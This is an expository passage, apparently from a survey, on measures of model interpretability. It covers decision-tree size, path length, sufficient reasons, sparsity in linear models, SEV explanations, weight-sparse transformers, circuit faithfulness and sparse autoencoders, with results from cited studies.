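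A split can be complicated even if it uses only one feature. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, put a curve at each inner node. A case goes left or right depending on the curve's height at its feature value, so one node can send low and high values left and middle values right. In their example with two features, an ordinary tree needs six splits and a depth of four, while a tree with curves needs two inner nodes.

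Upadhya and Cohen prove that this difference can be arbitrarily large. Suppose the correct class alternates 99 times as a single feature increases. An ordinary tree needs 99 splits, one for each change, but one split on a curve that crosses zero 99 times separates the classes equally well. The reader still has to understand all 99 crossings. The learning program builds each curve from a small ordinary tree on that feature, and the split count leaves out the splits inside that small tree.

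The curves can still be useful. Across 26 data sets, the best trees with curves averaged 86.3% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for CART. A plot may also show a feature's effect better than several splits scattered over a tree. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a curve can take more effort to understand than an ordinary split, and that researchers still need to test these trees with people.

### Repeated splits on one feature

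A count can also make a tree look more complicated than it is. Goldstein and Buja (2013), in *Penalized Split Criteria for Interpretable Trees*, describe a tree that predicts house prices in Boston. One path requires the share of residents with low social status to be above 14.4%, and later requires it to be above 19.85%. The second condition implies the first, so an explanation of the prediction can leave the first out. The conditions a path places on one numerical feature always reduce to a single range, however many there are.

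Goldstein and Buja therefore penalised splits that bring a new feature into a path. On diabetes data, one version of this penalty gave a tree with the same shape and training error as the tree without it, so the numbers of splits, nodes and leaves were identical. The original tree used seven features, but the new one used only blood glucose and so describes how risk varies with that one measurement. The penalty had little effect on predictions for new cases. In 80 tests on regression problems, it raised the error by more than 10% only once.

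Upadhya and Cohen see repeated splits as a drawback because they can make it harder to understand how the model uses a feature. The two views concern different tasks. Someone explaining one prediction can merge the conditions on a path, but finding the overall effect of glucose requires collecting the splits from the whole tree. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, by Souza, Cicalese, Laber and Molinaro, proposes a measure for the first task, the average number of features needed to explain a classification.

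### Small trees that change with the data

A small tree can still be a poor guide to which features matter, because slightly different data might have produced a very different tree. Bertsimas and Digalakis (2023), in *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models*, show this with records of 930 patients with sarcoma, a type of cancer. They trained one CART tree on half of the training data and another on all of it, as a hospital might do when more records become available. The first tree had a depth of 4 and used five features, while the second had a depth of 2 and used two. The second tree is simpler by any count of its parts, but a doctor used to the first might reasonably wonder why three of the features no longer matter.

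The usual cause is that several splits are almost equally good. Goldstein and Buja quote the creators of CART, who wrote that the choice between such splits is "almost random". A few extra patients can change the first split, and then everything below it changes too. A penalty on leaves does not prevent this. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.005 per leaf and still finds several near-optimal trees for each of its example data sets.

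Bertsimas and Digalakis look for a stable tree directly. They define the distance between two trees by matching each path in one tree with a similar path in the other, then comparing the feature ranges and predictions of the matched paths. They train many trees on random samples of the early data and many others on samples of the full data. They then calculate each later tree's average distance from the early trees, so that a hospital can weigh stability against accuracy. For sarcoma, the trees chosen with this method before and after the new records arrived used the same features and differed only by a small shift in one threshold.

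Across six medical data sets, the most stable trees were 38% closer to the early trees than the most accurate ones were, but their AUC was 0.763 rather than 0.80. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random patient who has the outcome than to one who does not.) The stable trees also had 22% fewer nodes, 43.5 against 55.9 on average. However, the second sarcoma tree shows that a hospital can't assume a stable tree is small or a small tree is stable.

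### Freitas's objections and the case for counting

In the 2014 position paper *Comprehensible Classification Models*, Alex Freitas objected to using size as the only criterion of comprehensibility, partly because size measures a model's form and not its content. If the lending tree tested whether the applicant's house number is odd instead of whether they had missed a payment, it would still have 3 splits and 4 leaves, but it would make no sense to a loan officer. Freitas recommended also considering constraints from the field, such as that a higher debt should never make a loan more likely, because users more readily accept models that satisfy them.

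Another objection is that a model can be too simple for its users to trust. A doctor may refuse to believe that a single test is enough to diagnose a complicated disease. Fürnkranz and colleagues would call this an objection about plausibility, since the doctor understands the model but doesn't believe it. It still matters in practice, because a readable tree doesn't help a hospital if its doctors ignore it.

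Both objections are convincing against using size as the only criterion, but neither is a reason to stop counting. Counting takes almost no effort, and anyone who counts the leaves of the same tree gets the same number. A learning algorithm can also use the count during training, when the search for an optimal tree may compare millions of candidates, too many for people to rate. Experiments have found that the number of leaves is related to how well people understand trees.

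Size measures meant for all kinds of models work less well. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, lists depth and number of nodes for trees, and the explanation's file size in bytes as a general measure. But renaming "missed payment" to "x7" would shrink the file while making the tree harder to read.

Counts are fairest when two trees use the same kind of splits on the same features and are about equally accurate. The last condition is necessary because a single leaf that ignores the applicant would otherwise always win. If the trees differ in accuracy, a researcher can compare the learning methods over a range of sizes. Van der Linden and colleagues do this with size-weighted accuracy:

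SWA = Σ (accuracyᵢ / i) / Σ (1 / i)

Here accuracyᵢ is the accuracy with i leaves, and both sums run from 1 to the largest size of interest. Accuracy with 2 leaves counts five times as much as accuracy with 10, so methods that predict well with small trees score higher. On one synthetic data set, with up to 20 leaves, the optimal method scored 84.7% and CART 84.0%. The weights 1/i are a convention, and a lender whose officers can comfortably read 10 leaves might prefer to compare the methods only at that size.

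## Depth, path length and unnecessary conditions

The number of leaves measures the size of the whole tree, while depth limits the work of following one path. In a tree of depth 5, no applicant passes through more than five splits, but the whole tree can have from 5 to 31 splits if each split has two branches.

Trees of the same size can also differ in depth. A balanced tree with 15 splits has a depth of 4, because every path passes through four splits. In a chain, such as the three-sign lending tree, one branch of each split ends immediately, so a chain with 15 splits has a depth of 15.

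### Average path length

Depth describes the longest path, which very few inputs may take. The average path length is the mean number of splits that an input passes:

average path length = Σ (share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (splits on the way to it)

The sum runs over all leaves. Suppose each of the lender's three warning signs appears in half of all applicants, independently of the others. Half of the applicants then reach a leaf of the lending tree after one split, a quarter after two and a quarter after three, so the average number of splits is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. If each sign appears in only one applicant in ten, the shares are 10%, 9% and 81%, and the average is 2.71.

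Average path length depends on the data as well as the tree, so a change in the data can reverse a comparison between two trees. In the chain with 15 splits, the average is 2.0 if each sign is present half the time and 7.9 if each is present one time in ten. The balanced tree has an average of 4 either way. A researcher who reports an average path length therefore has to state which inputs it was averaged over.

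The order of the tests also affects the average path length. If half of the applicants have high debts and a tenth have each of the other signs, the lending tree has an average path length of 2.35 tests. Testing debts first would lower this to 1.95 without changing the number of splits, the number of leaves or the depth.

### Tree regularization

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sparsity*, used average path length to train neural networks that a small decision tree can imitate. They wanted people to be able to work through a prediction by hand, and average path length is the mean number of yes/no tests this takes. They preferred it to the number of nodes, which could penalise an accurate tree that has short paths for most cases and needs complicated logic only for a few outliers.

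Ordinary training looks for weights W that make the network's errors small. Tree regularization adds a penalty:

minimise: errors(W) + λ × Ω(W)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Ω(W) takes three steps to calculate:

1. Run the network on a set of training cases and record its yes/no predictions.
2. Fit a decision tree to these predictions and prune it.
3. Calculate the tree's average path length on the same cases.

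A network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and choosing each one requires knowing whether it would raise or lower the penalty. Fitting a tree does not show this, because a tiny change in a weight may leave the tree unchanged or alter it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, smaller network to estimate the average path length from the first network's weights. They trained it on sets of weights that the first network had held during training and on random sets, each paired with its true path length.

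Tree regularization was tested on networks that process sequences, including hourly records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Among networks that trees of the same average path length (from 2 to 10 splits) could imitate, those trained with tree regularization had an AUC 0.05 to 0.1 higher than those trained with standard penalties on the weights. Trees trained directly on the data were noticeably less accurate than the tree-regularized networks.

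The network still makes the predictions, so the tree is a surrogate and its faithfulness to the network matters. Across 12 prediction tasks, the trees agreed with their networks on 81% to 93% of test cases. Agreement was lowest for deaths in hospital among the sepsis patients. A clinician reading a tree for that outcome noticed that it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death, and some with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a clue to variables missing from the data, but the tree disagrees with its network about one patient in five, so the pattern might exist only in the tree.

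Schaaf, Huber and Maucher (2019), in *Enhancing Decision Tree based Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks through L1-Orthogonal Regularization*, got usable results with the method on only three of eight data sets. Training took 30 to 70 times as long as with their own method, which penalises the weights directly so that a tree can more easily copy the network's decision boundaries.

Schaaf and colleagues also found a case where a very short path was unhelpful. The task was to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, using data on 22 characteristics of 8,124 mushrooms. They learned hardly anything about the network from a tree with an average path length of 1, whose only split tested whether the mushroom had no odour. They considered another tree, with an average path length of 6.1, more informative because a reader could see which combinations of characteristics led to each prediction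 and which characteristics came first.

This was the researchers' own judgement, and the two trees imitated different networks. If the first network relied on odour alone, one split describes it completely. But that network had an AUC of only 0.88, so given one edible and one poisonous mushroom, it rated the edible one as more likely to be poisonous about one time in eight. A developer who minimises path length without watching accuracy will end up with trees like this.

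### Sufficient reasons

Even a short path can contain conditions that make no difference to the prediction. Suppose an applicant's only warning sign is a new job. The applicant's path through the lending tree has three conditions: no missed payment, no high debts and a new job. But the lender rejects everybody with a new job, so the first two conditions are irrelevant to the rejection.

The notion of a sufficient reason makes this precise. Let f be the model and v the input to explain. A set S of features is sufficient if, for every possible input x,

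if xᵢ = vᵢ for every feature i in S, then f(x) = f(v)

S is a sufficient reason if it meets this condition and dropping any feature from it would break the condition. For numerical predictions, *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) replaces "the same prediction" with "a prediction that differs by at most δ", where the user chooses δ.

An input can have several sufficient reasons of different lengths. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a small tree that recognises *Cattleya* orchids from four features: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth, in which side shoots continue the plant. For an orchid with all four features, the path through the tree tests all four. One sufficient reason is fragrant flowers and sympodial growth. Another is one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. The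 second reason is longer, but none of its conditions can be dropped.

A sufficient reason may also lie outside the path. An applicant with a missed payment and high debts reaches a refusal at the first split of the lending tree, so the path includes only the missed payment. The high debts would have been enough for a refusal on their own, so the lender will still refuse the loan if the applicant proves that the payment arrived on time. To change a decision, a person has to change at least one feature in every sufficient reason for it, and the path may show only one of those reasons.

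### Paths that must contain unnecessary conditions

A better learning algorithm cannot always avoid this problem. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) prove this using the lender's policy of rejecting if at least one of m signs is present, for any m.

Any one sign is enough for rejection, so whichever sign the tree tests first, the branch where it is present ends in "reject". The other branch must apply the same policy to the remaining m − 1 signs. This repeats until no signs are left, so every tree for this policy that never tests a sign twice is a chain with m splits. An applicant who has only the last sign tested reaches "reject" after m conditions, although the last condition alone is sufficient. That path is m times as long as the explanation, and changing the order of the tests only changes which applicants are affected.

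With ten signs, the paths contain 65 conditions in total, 45 of them unnecessary. The tree is already as small as possible, so a penalty on leaves cannot remove the unnecessary conditions.

An optimal tree can avoid unnecessary conditions. For the lender that rejects employees only for missed payments and self-employed applicants only for high debts, the optimal tree has three splits, and each path has two conditions, both necessary. A greedy learner builds a larger tree for this policy, and four of its six paths contain an unnecessary condition.

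Izza and colleagues also prove that a tree is free of unnecessary conditions exactly when none of its paths, written as if-then rules, can be shortened. A tree's rules never overlap, since each input follows exactly one path, and few sets of rules are both non-overlapping and impossible to shorten. In the policy with m signs, for instance, the short rules "reject if there is a missed payment" and "reject if debts are high" overlap for anyone with both signs. Izza and colleagues therefore expected trees without unnecessary conditions to be extremely unlikely in practice.

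### Measurements on learned and published trees

To see how common the problem is, they trained trees on 67 public data sets with two programs, Interpretable AI (IAI) and ITI. IAI is designed to learn readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. On average, 32.1% of the paths in IAI's trees and 46.9% of those in ITI's contained at least one unnecessary feature.

Individual trees differ widely from these averages. In IAI's tree for data about cars, 86% of the 22 paths had unnecessary features, and on those paths an average of 45% of the features were unnecessary. In its tree for handwritten digits, none of the 61 paths had any. Trees without unnecessary conditions are therefore less rare than the researchers expected, but they can still be hard to read, since few people could take in 61 paths.

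On average, the affected paths covered 20.1% of all possible inputs for IAI and 37.7% for ITI. These percentages weight every combination of feature values equally, so they do not measure how many real people would get an explanation that is too long. The percentages may also be too low, because some conditions are necessary only for combinations that never occur.

The gap was largest in deep trees. One path in a tree for thyroid data had 40 tests, while sufficient reasons for its prediction contained only five or six features. Some of this gap may come from repeated tests on the same numerical feature, which a reader can merge.

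Izza and colleagues also examined 24 trees from textbooks and other publications, and every tree had at least one path with an unnecessary feature. One was the heart-attack test from the creators of CART. It classifies patients with low blood pressure as high risk and younger patients with higher pressure as low risk. For older patients with higher pressure, the classification depends on whether they have sinus tachycardia. An older patient with tachycardia is classified as high risk whatever their blood pressure, so that path needs only two of its three conditions, age and tachycardia. A doctor who read out the whole path might lead the patient to think that the higher blood pressure had contributed to the result.

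Trees that other researchers had published as optimal and sparse did no better. The programs OSDT and GOSDT search for such trees. The monk data sets are artificial puzzles.

| Data | Program | Paths | Paths with unnecessary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monk 1 | OSDT | 7 | 4 |
| Noughts and crosses | OSDT | 8 | 6 |
| Reoffending | OSDT | 5 | 3 |
| Monk 2 | GOSDT | 9 | 5 |
| Monk 2 | CART | 16 | 10 |

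On the second monk data set, GOSDT's tree has just over half as many paths as CART's, but the share of paths with unnecessary features is almost the same. In the tree for noughts and crosses, one path tests five squares, although an X in each of the two right-hand corners is enough to determine the prediction. In the reoffending tree, the path for a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes tests for juvenile crimes, but the prediction would be the same if the person had committed some. These are only a few published examples, but they fit the theory, because minimising errors and leaves does not penalise unnecessary conditions.

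### Removing conditions after training

Izza and colleagues conclude that if interpretability means short explanations, "decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable". They recommend computing the explanations instead, which is easy for trees. Their program goes through the features on a path one at a time, letting each take any value and checking whether a leaf with a different prediction becomes reachable. If one does, the program keeps the feature. Otherwise, it drops the feature permanently.

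For the applicant whose only warning sign is a new job, the program first frees the missed payment. The tree's only "accept" leaf requires a longer time in the job, so it remains out of reach, and the program drops the missed-payment condition. It drops the condition on high debts for the same reason. When the program frees the time in the job, the "accept" leaf becomes reachable, so this condition stays and the explanation is "new job".

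Removing the unnecessary conditions from one path takes polynomial time, at most proportional to the size of the tree times the number of features. For IAI's trees, which took an average of 70 seconds to train, removing them from a whole tree took an average of 0.06 seconds. The result cannot be shortened further, but it may not be the shortest sufficient reason, which is NP-hard to find.

People who recommend trees often treat a path as the shortest explanation of a prediction, and this is a strong argument against doing so. It is a weaker argument against the interpretability of trees, because it depends on equating interpretability with short explanations. A tree with unnecessary conditions can still be simulatable in Lipton's sense, since the conditions only make the calculation longer.

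Removing unnecessary conditions from an explanation does not shorten the path through the tree. The program that removes them works on the finished tree, so its output is a post-hoc explanation, though a completely faithful one. An officer who traces the tree by hand still has to check for a missed payment and high debts before reaching the question about the job. Path length measures this work, which can be greater than the length of the sufficient reason the officer has to give the applicant.

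The officer also cannot tell from the path alone which conditions to leave out, because that requires comparing the path with every path to a different decision. Anyone can do this by eye for the lending tree, but most people would need the program for a tree with 60 leaves. To that extent, Izza and colleagues are right that people cannot simply read the best explanation off a tree.

A computed explanation can also leave out too much. Audemard and colleagues found that one image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons in a decision tree, and that two of them could differ on many pixels, so someone who saw only one would know little about the others. They therefore suggest reporting which features appear in every sufficient reason and which appear in at least one. A program can find both sets in polynomial time. For the orchid, sympodial growth appears in both reasons,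 and each of the other three features appears in one.

### Explanation size

Another approach is to build trees whose paths are easier to summarise. Cicalese and colleagues define the explanation size of a leaf as the number of different features tested on the way to it. Unlike path length, this counts repeated tests on one feature only once. A tree's average explanation size weights each leaf by the share of cases that reach it, as average path length does.

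Their example comes from data on faults in electric motors. A tree grown with CART and one grown with their own method each have a leaf that predicts the same class and contains about 11,500 training cases. In the CART tree, the rule for the leaf combines a range for one measurement with limits on two others, giving an explanation size of 3. In the other tree, the rule is a range for a single measurement, so the explanation size is 1.

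Using few features might require many tests on each, and so a much deeper tree. Cicalese and colleagues prove that the cost is limited. For any set of n training cases that a tree can classify without errors, some tree has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and also satisfies

depth ≤ 2 × (smallest possible depth) + log₂ n

With 1,000 cases and a smallest possible depth of 6, the depth is at most about 22. The proof starts from a tree in which each split has one branch for every value of a feature, so no path needs to test a feature twice. It then replaces each split with a series of yes/no tests on the same feature, arranged so that branches with many cases need few tests. The guarantee applies to the best possible tree, which may take too long to find, and a depth of 22 would be a lot for a loan officer to trace. The paper also proves that a tree cannot always be best on both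 measures, because for some data sets, making the tree shallower than the guaranteed depth by a constant factor forces some path to use many more features.

Their practical algorithm resembles CART but slightly favours features already tested on the path, much as Goldstein and Buja's penalty on new features does. On 20 data sets, with a maximum depth of 6, its average explanation size was 2.93, against 3.97 for CART, and average accuracy was practically the same, at 82.3% and 82.2%. For data on credit card defaults, explanation size fell from 4.29 to 1.45 without loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points on a letter recognition task but rose by seven on the motor data.

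Explanation size does not measure unnecessary conditions, however. If every feature has only two values, no path needs to test one twice, so explanation size equals path length. The lending tree is an example:

| Applicant | Splits passed | Explanation size | Features in the shortest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| High debts, no missed payment | 2 | 2 | 1 |
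| New job only | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| No warning signs | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If each warning sign is present half the time, the average number of splits and the average explanation size are both 1.75, while the shortest sufficient reasons have 1.25 features on average. If each sign is present one time in ten, the first two averages are 2.71 and the third is 2.46. The gap is narrower because most applicants then have no warning signs, and the lender must mention all three features to justify accepting them.

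## Sparsity in linear models and in neural networks

A linear model uses every feature with a non-zero weight in every prediction, so, unlike a decision tree, it has no paths. Researchers usually measure its size by counting the non-zero weights, and call the model sparse if there are few. If a lender's model includes 5,000 facts about each applicant but 4,990 of them have a weight of zero, a loan officer has only ten weights to read.

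### Setting weights to zero

Ordinary training rarely makes a weight exactly zero, since even an irrelevant feature is slightly correlated with the outcome in a finite sample. Developers therefore have to impose sparsity. The direct way is to limit the count to some number k:

minimise: average loss(w), subject to: number of non-zero weights ≤ k

This gives the best model with at most k features, but it can be slow to find. There are 142,506 ways to choose 5 features from 30, and about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 from 100. Programs can skip many of these combinations, as they do with optimal trees, but the problem is NP-hard in general.

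The lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, puts a price on the total size of the weights instead:

minimise: average loss(w) + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₚ|)

Here p is the number of features, and a higher λ gives more zeros. For the usual losses, a program can solve this problem quickly even with thousands of features.

Suppose a lender predicts how many days late a customer will pay. The four features are uncorrelated, and the lender has rescaled each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The loss is half the squared error, and λ is 1.5.

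| Training method | Missed payments | Debts | Time in job | House number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5 | 3 | −1 | 0.4 |
| At most two non-zero weights | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasso | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on squared weights, (λ/2) × Σw² | 2 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 0.16 |

With uncorrelated features, the lasso moves every weight towards zero by λ, stopping at zero. The squared penalty divides every weight by 1 + λ, which never produces a zero. The lasso picks the same two features as the direct limit but also shrinks their weights, so its average squared error rises by 5.66, compared with 1.16 for the direct limit. Developers often use the lasso to choose the features and then retrain on them without the penalty.

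The lasso penalty also depends on the units of the features, unlike the number of non-zero weights. To give the same predictions, the weight on debts must be 1,000 times larger when debts are measured in thousands of euros rather than in euros, which makes its penalty 1,000 times larger too. This is why the lender rescaled the features first.

### Seven items, or four

Researchers often justify sparsity by the limits of human memory. *Sparse and Faithful Explanations Without Sparse Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites George Miller's 1956 paper on the "magical number seven" for the claim that people can handle only about seven things at once. Miller's conclusions were more modest. He had noticed that people could reliably tell apart about seven tones of different pitch and repeat back about seven unrelated items they had just heard, and he suspected that the match between the two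 numbers was a coincidence. In 2001, Nelson Cowan argued that people do well on such memory tests partly by rehearsing and grouping the items, and that the limit is about four when they can't.

These memory tests concern items that are no longer in view, whereas a printed model stays on the page. A doctor using the table of points for sleep apnoea adds the points one row at a time and has to remember only the running total. A table with 20 rows would take longer and allow more mistakes, but neither Miller's nor Cowan's findings suggest that the doctor would suddenly fail at the fifth or eighth row.

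The findings are more relevant when writing things down doesn't help. A doctor who wants to use a test from memory has to learn it first, and someone imagining how six features would act together has to keep several intermediate results in mind. Even then, the limit applies to familiar units, or "chunks", rather than to the model's weights. A specialist might remember age, weight and blood pressure as one risk profile, while a patient would have to remember three separate facts.

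A memory limit would also be a poor reason to prefer two weights to three, since both are below it. Yet developers who minimise the number of weights treat every removal as an improvement. The only way to find out whether it is an improvement is to give people printed models, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with models of two and eight features.

### What a short list of weights leaves out

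When two features carry nearly the same information, a sparse linear model, like a tree, needs only one of them, and a small change in the sample can affect which one it keeps. In the extreme case, a lender's records list debts twice, under two names. A model limited to one non-zero weight can use either copy equally well. The lasso may keep both, because weights of 1.5 and 1.5 give the same predictions and the same penalty as 3 and 0 or 0 and 3.

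*Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) gives two scoring systems that use the same data to predict whether a bank's marketing call will win a new account. One has three conditions on an interest rate and one on consumer prices. The other has none of these conditions but gives points to clients aged 75 or over, which the first does not. Someone who read only the first system would therefore get a different idea of what matters from someone who read only the second. Correlated features may not be the only reason for the difference, because the two learning methods have different aims.

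A feature left out of a model can still affect predictions through a correlated feature. Suppose a lender's linear model predicts the risk of default from an applicant's age and length of credit history. Both features are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, their weights are −2 and −1, and their correlation is 0.8. If the lender drops age and retrains the model, the weight on credit history becomes −1 + 0.8 × (−2) = −2.6. Applicants who are one standard deviation older have credit histories 0.8 standard deviations longer on average, so their scores are 2.08 lower, compared with 2.8 lower in the full model. The model without age therefore keeps about three quarters of the difference between older and younger applicants.

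Even among the remaining features, the one with the largest weight may not be the most important. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the extreme case of a feature that has the same value for everyone, so it cannot distinguish one person from another, whatever its weight. A short list of weights is also little help if the features are anonymous codes.

### Short explanations from models that are not sparse

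A rejected applicant may not need the whole model to be small, as long as the reasons for one decision are few. Sun and colleagues, a group that includes Rudin, call this decision sparsity and measure it with the Sparse Explanation Value (SEV). They compare the applicant with a reference, such as a person with typical values for every feature, whom the model rates as low risk. There are two main versions:

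- SEV⁺ is the smallest number of the applicant's feature values that would make the reference person high risk too.
- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of features that the applicant would have to change to the reference values to become low risk.

In their example, a model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents a home, wants to borrow more than $10,000 and has a high school education. The reference person has a mortgage, wants to borrow between $5,000 and $10,000 and has a bachelor's degree. The larger loan alone would make the reference person high risk, so SEV⁺ is 1. But SEV⁻ is 2, because the applicant would need a smaller loan and either a mortgage or a bachelor's degree to avoid the rating. The size of the loan is therefore a short and true reason for the rating, but telling the applicant only to borrow less would be bad advice.

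An SEV⁺ explanation also guarantees less than a sufficient reason does, because it only has to hold when the other features have their reference values.

Models that use many features often have low SEVs. On German credit data, a neural network and a set of boosted trees used up to all 20 features, but their average SEV⁺ was 1.04 and 1.10, and their average SEV⁻ was 1.58 for both. Sun and colleagues also trained models to have a low SEV directly. On census data about income, they compared logistic regressions trained with different penalties:

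| Penalty | Weights equal to zero | Average SEV⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 87.9% | 1.95 |
| Squared weights | 0.09% | 2.30 |
| High SEV⁺ | 0% | 1.00 |

The model with no zero weights had the shortest explanations, with a negligible loss of accuracy. Anyone who only wants short reasons for single decisions can therefore get them without a sparse model. But a regulator who wants to read the whole policy still has to consider every weight, and an applicant cannot check the explanation without running the model.

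A short reason may also be useless to the person being scored. Nobody can change their age to get a better score, so Sun and colleagues ruled out age and sex as reasons on the COMPAS data. They then found no explanation for 34% of the people a linear model rated as likely to reoffend. Training for low SEV cut this to 3%, but accuracy fell from 68% to 65%.

Comparing people with a typical person can also hide faults in a model. For one man in the COMPAS data, another method, DiCE, found that the prediction would change from "will reoffend" to "won't reoffend" if his number of juvenile crimes rose from 1 to 5. SEV⁻ gave the more sensible answer that his prior offences would have to fall from 2 to 1. Sun and colleagues call DiCE's answer nonsensical. It is nonsensical as advice, but it is true of the model, and anyone checking the model for errors would want to know about it.

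### Transformers with few connections

Ordinary neural networks are dense, meaning that each unit connects to every unit in the next layer and nearly all the weights are non-zero. Many of their units respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to name. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to avoid this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by training transformers in which each unit has only a few connections. (This is a different Gao from the one who led the survey of interpretable language models.) Unlike the developers of language models built around named concepts, they did not tell the network which concepts to use.

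They trained the networks to predict the next token in Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with a dense network and gradually reduced the share of weights they kept, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. This directly limits the number of non-zero weights, like the first method for linear models. They also limited how many units could be active, so that about one in four had a non-zero output at a time.

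A network with millions of non-zero weights is still too large to read, so the team scored interpretability by the size of circuits, the parts of the network that each perform one task. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest set of nodes (units and the channels that carry information between layers) that could still do the task to a fixed standard. The program froze every other node at its average activity. The score is the geometric mean, across tasks, of the number of connections left in the circuit, so that one huge circuit doesn't dominate.

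Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall performance on Python code. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit early in the network detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the prediction.

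Understanding another circuit let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average. The full model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a low count. But the team studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

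Gao and colleagues acknowledge that circuit size is "only a proxy for interpretability". The number of non-zero weights is an even less direct measure. When they made a network wider but kept the number of non-zero weights the same, it performed better and its circuits became smaller. Two networks with the same number of non-zero weights can therefore differ in how easily people can analyze them.

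Making a network sparser without changing its size lowered its performance. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, and the team struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, both problems remained in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

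They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two to compute similar things at each layer, with "bridges" that translate between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A second test, on colons, had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary.

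### Small circuits can be the wrong circuits

A circuit that performs a task may not be what the full network uses. In a follow-up, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained sparse models on simple stories and largely confirmed that their circuits were smaller, although the advantage was less clear on one of three tasks. Drori then ran the search program on an absurd task, predicting "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task of choosing between "he" and "she" took about 10 nodes. By selecting which nodes to delete, the program had in effect built a new mechanism from parts of the old one.

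Another task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names in a sentence. In the sentences Drori used for the search, one person was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by looking at the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the required standard. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both people were the same sex. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have used a different method from those circuits.

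The OpenAI team set deleted nodes to their average, but Drori set them to zero, which made this problem more likely. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, and later suspected that averages would have given more faithful ones, with about 100 nodes for a simple pronoun task. If so, selecting for small circuits favored the worse method. These results are evidence against the search program and against using circuit size as the only goal, but not against sparse training.

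Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, find the places in a text where the model's predictions change, and have a language model write a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speaking". They then test the rule on new text. A rule passes if it covers no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applies recovers at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovers at most 25%.

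In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the non-zero weights had a rule that reliably passed. Drori trained a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, which allow the fairest comparison. The share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no short description that works. Some may need a longer one, and some have so little effect that there is hardly anything to describe.

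Researchers can also limit how many units are active and leave the weights dense. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) did this in *Sparse Transformer* with a small language model trained on children's stories. Only 8 of the 8,192 units in each layer's main processing block can be active at a time. A separate language model described each unit from passages that activated it, then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages would activate it. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for random guessing. The loss in performance was also easier to make up than with sparse weights. Within the range tested, going from 64 active units to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide. Nobody has shown that this holds for large models.

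### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to networks that are already trained. They are post-hoc tools, so the sparsity belongs to the autoencoder and not to the network it explains. The autoencoder takes the list of numbers x inside the network at some point in a text and converts it into the activities h of a much larger set of features, most of them zero. It then rebuilds x as well as it can from the active features. In the basic version, training looks for the weights that

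minimise: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (h₁ + h₂ + h₃ + …)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list and no h is negative. The second term is the lasso's penalty, applied to activities instead of weights. Other versions directly limit the number of active features.

Nobody knows the correct features of a language model, so researchers have mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild x with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give an extreme example of how this can go wrong. An autoencoder with unlimited features could assign a separate one to every possible x, and would then rebuild every x perfectly with a single active feature without explaining anything.

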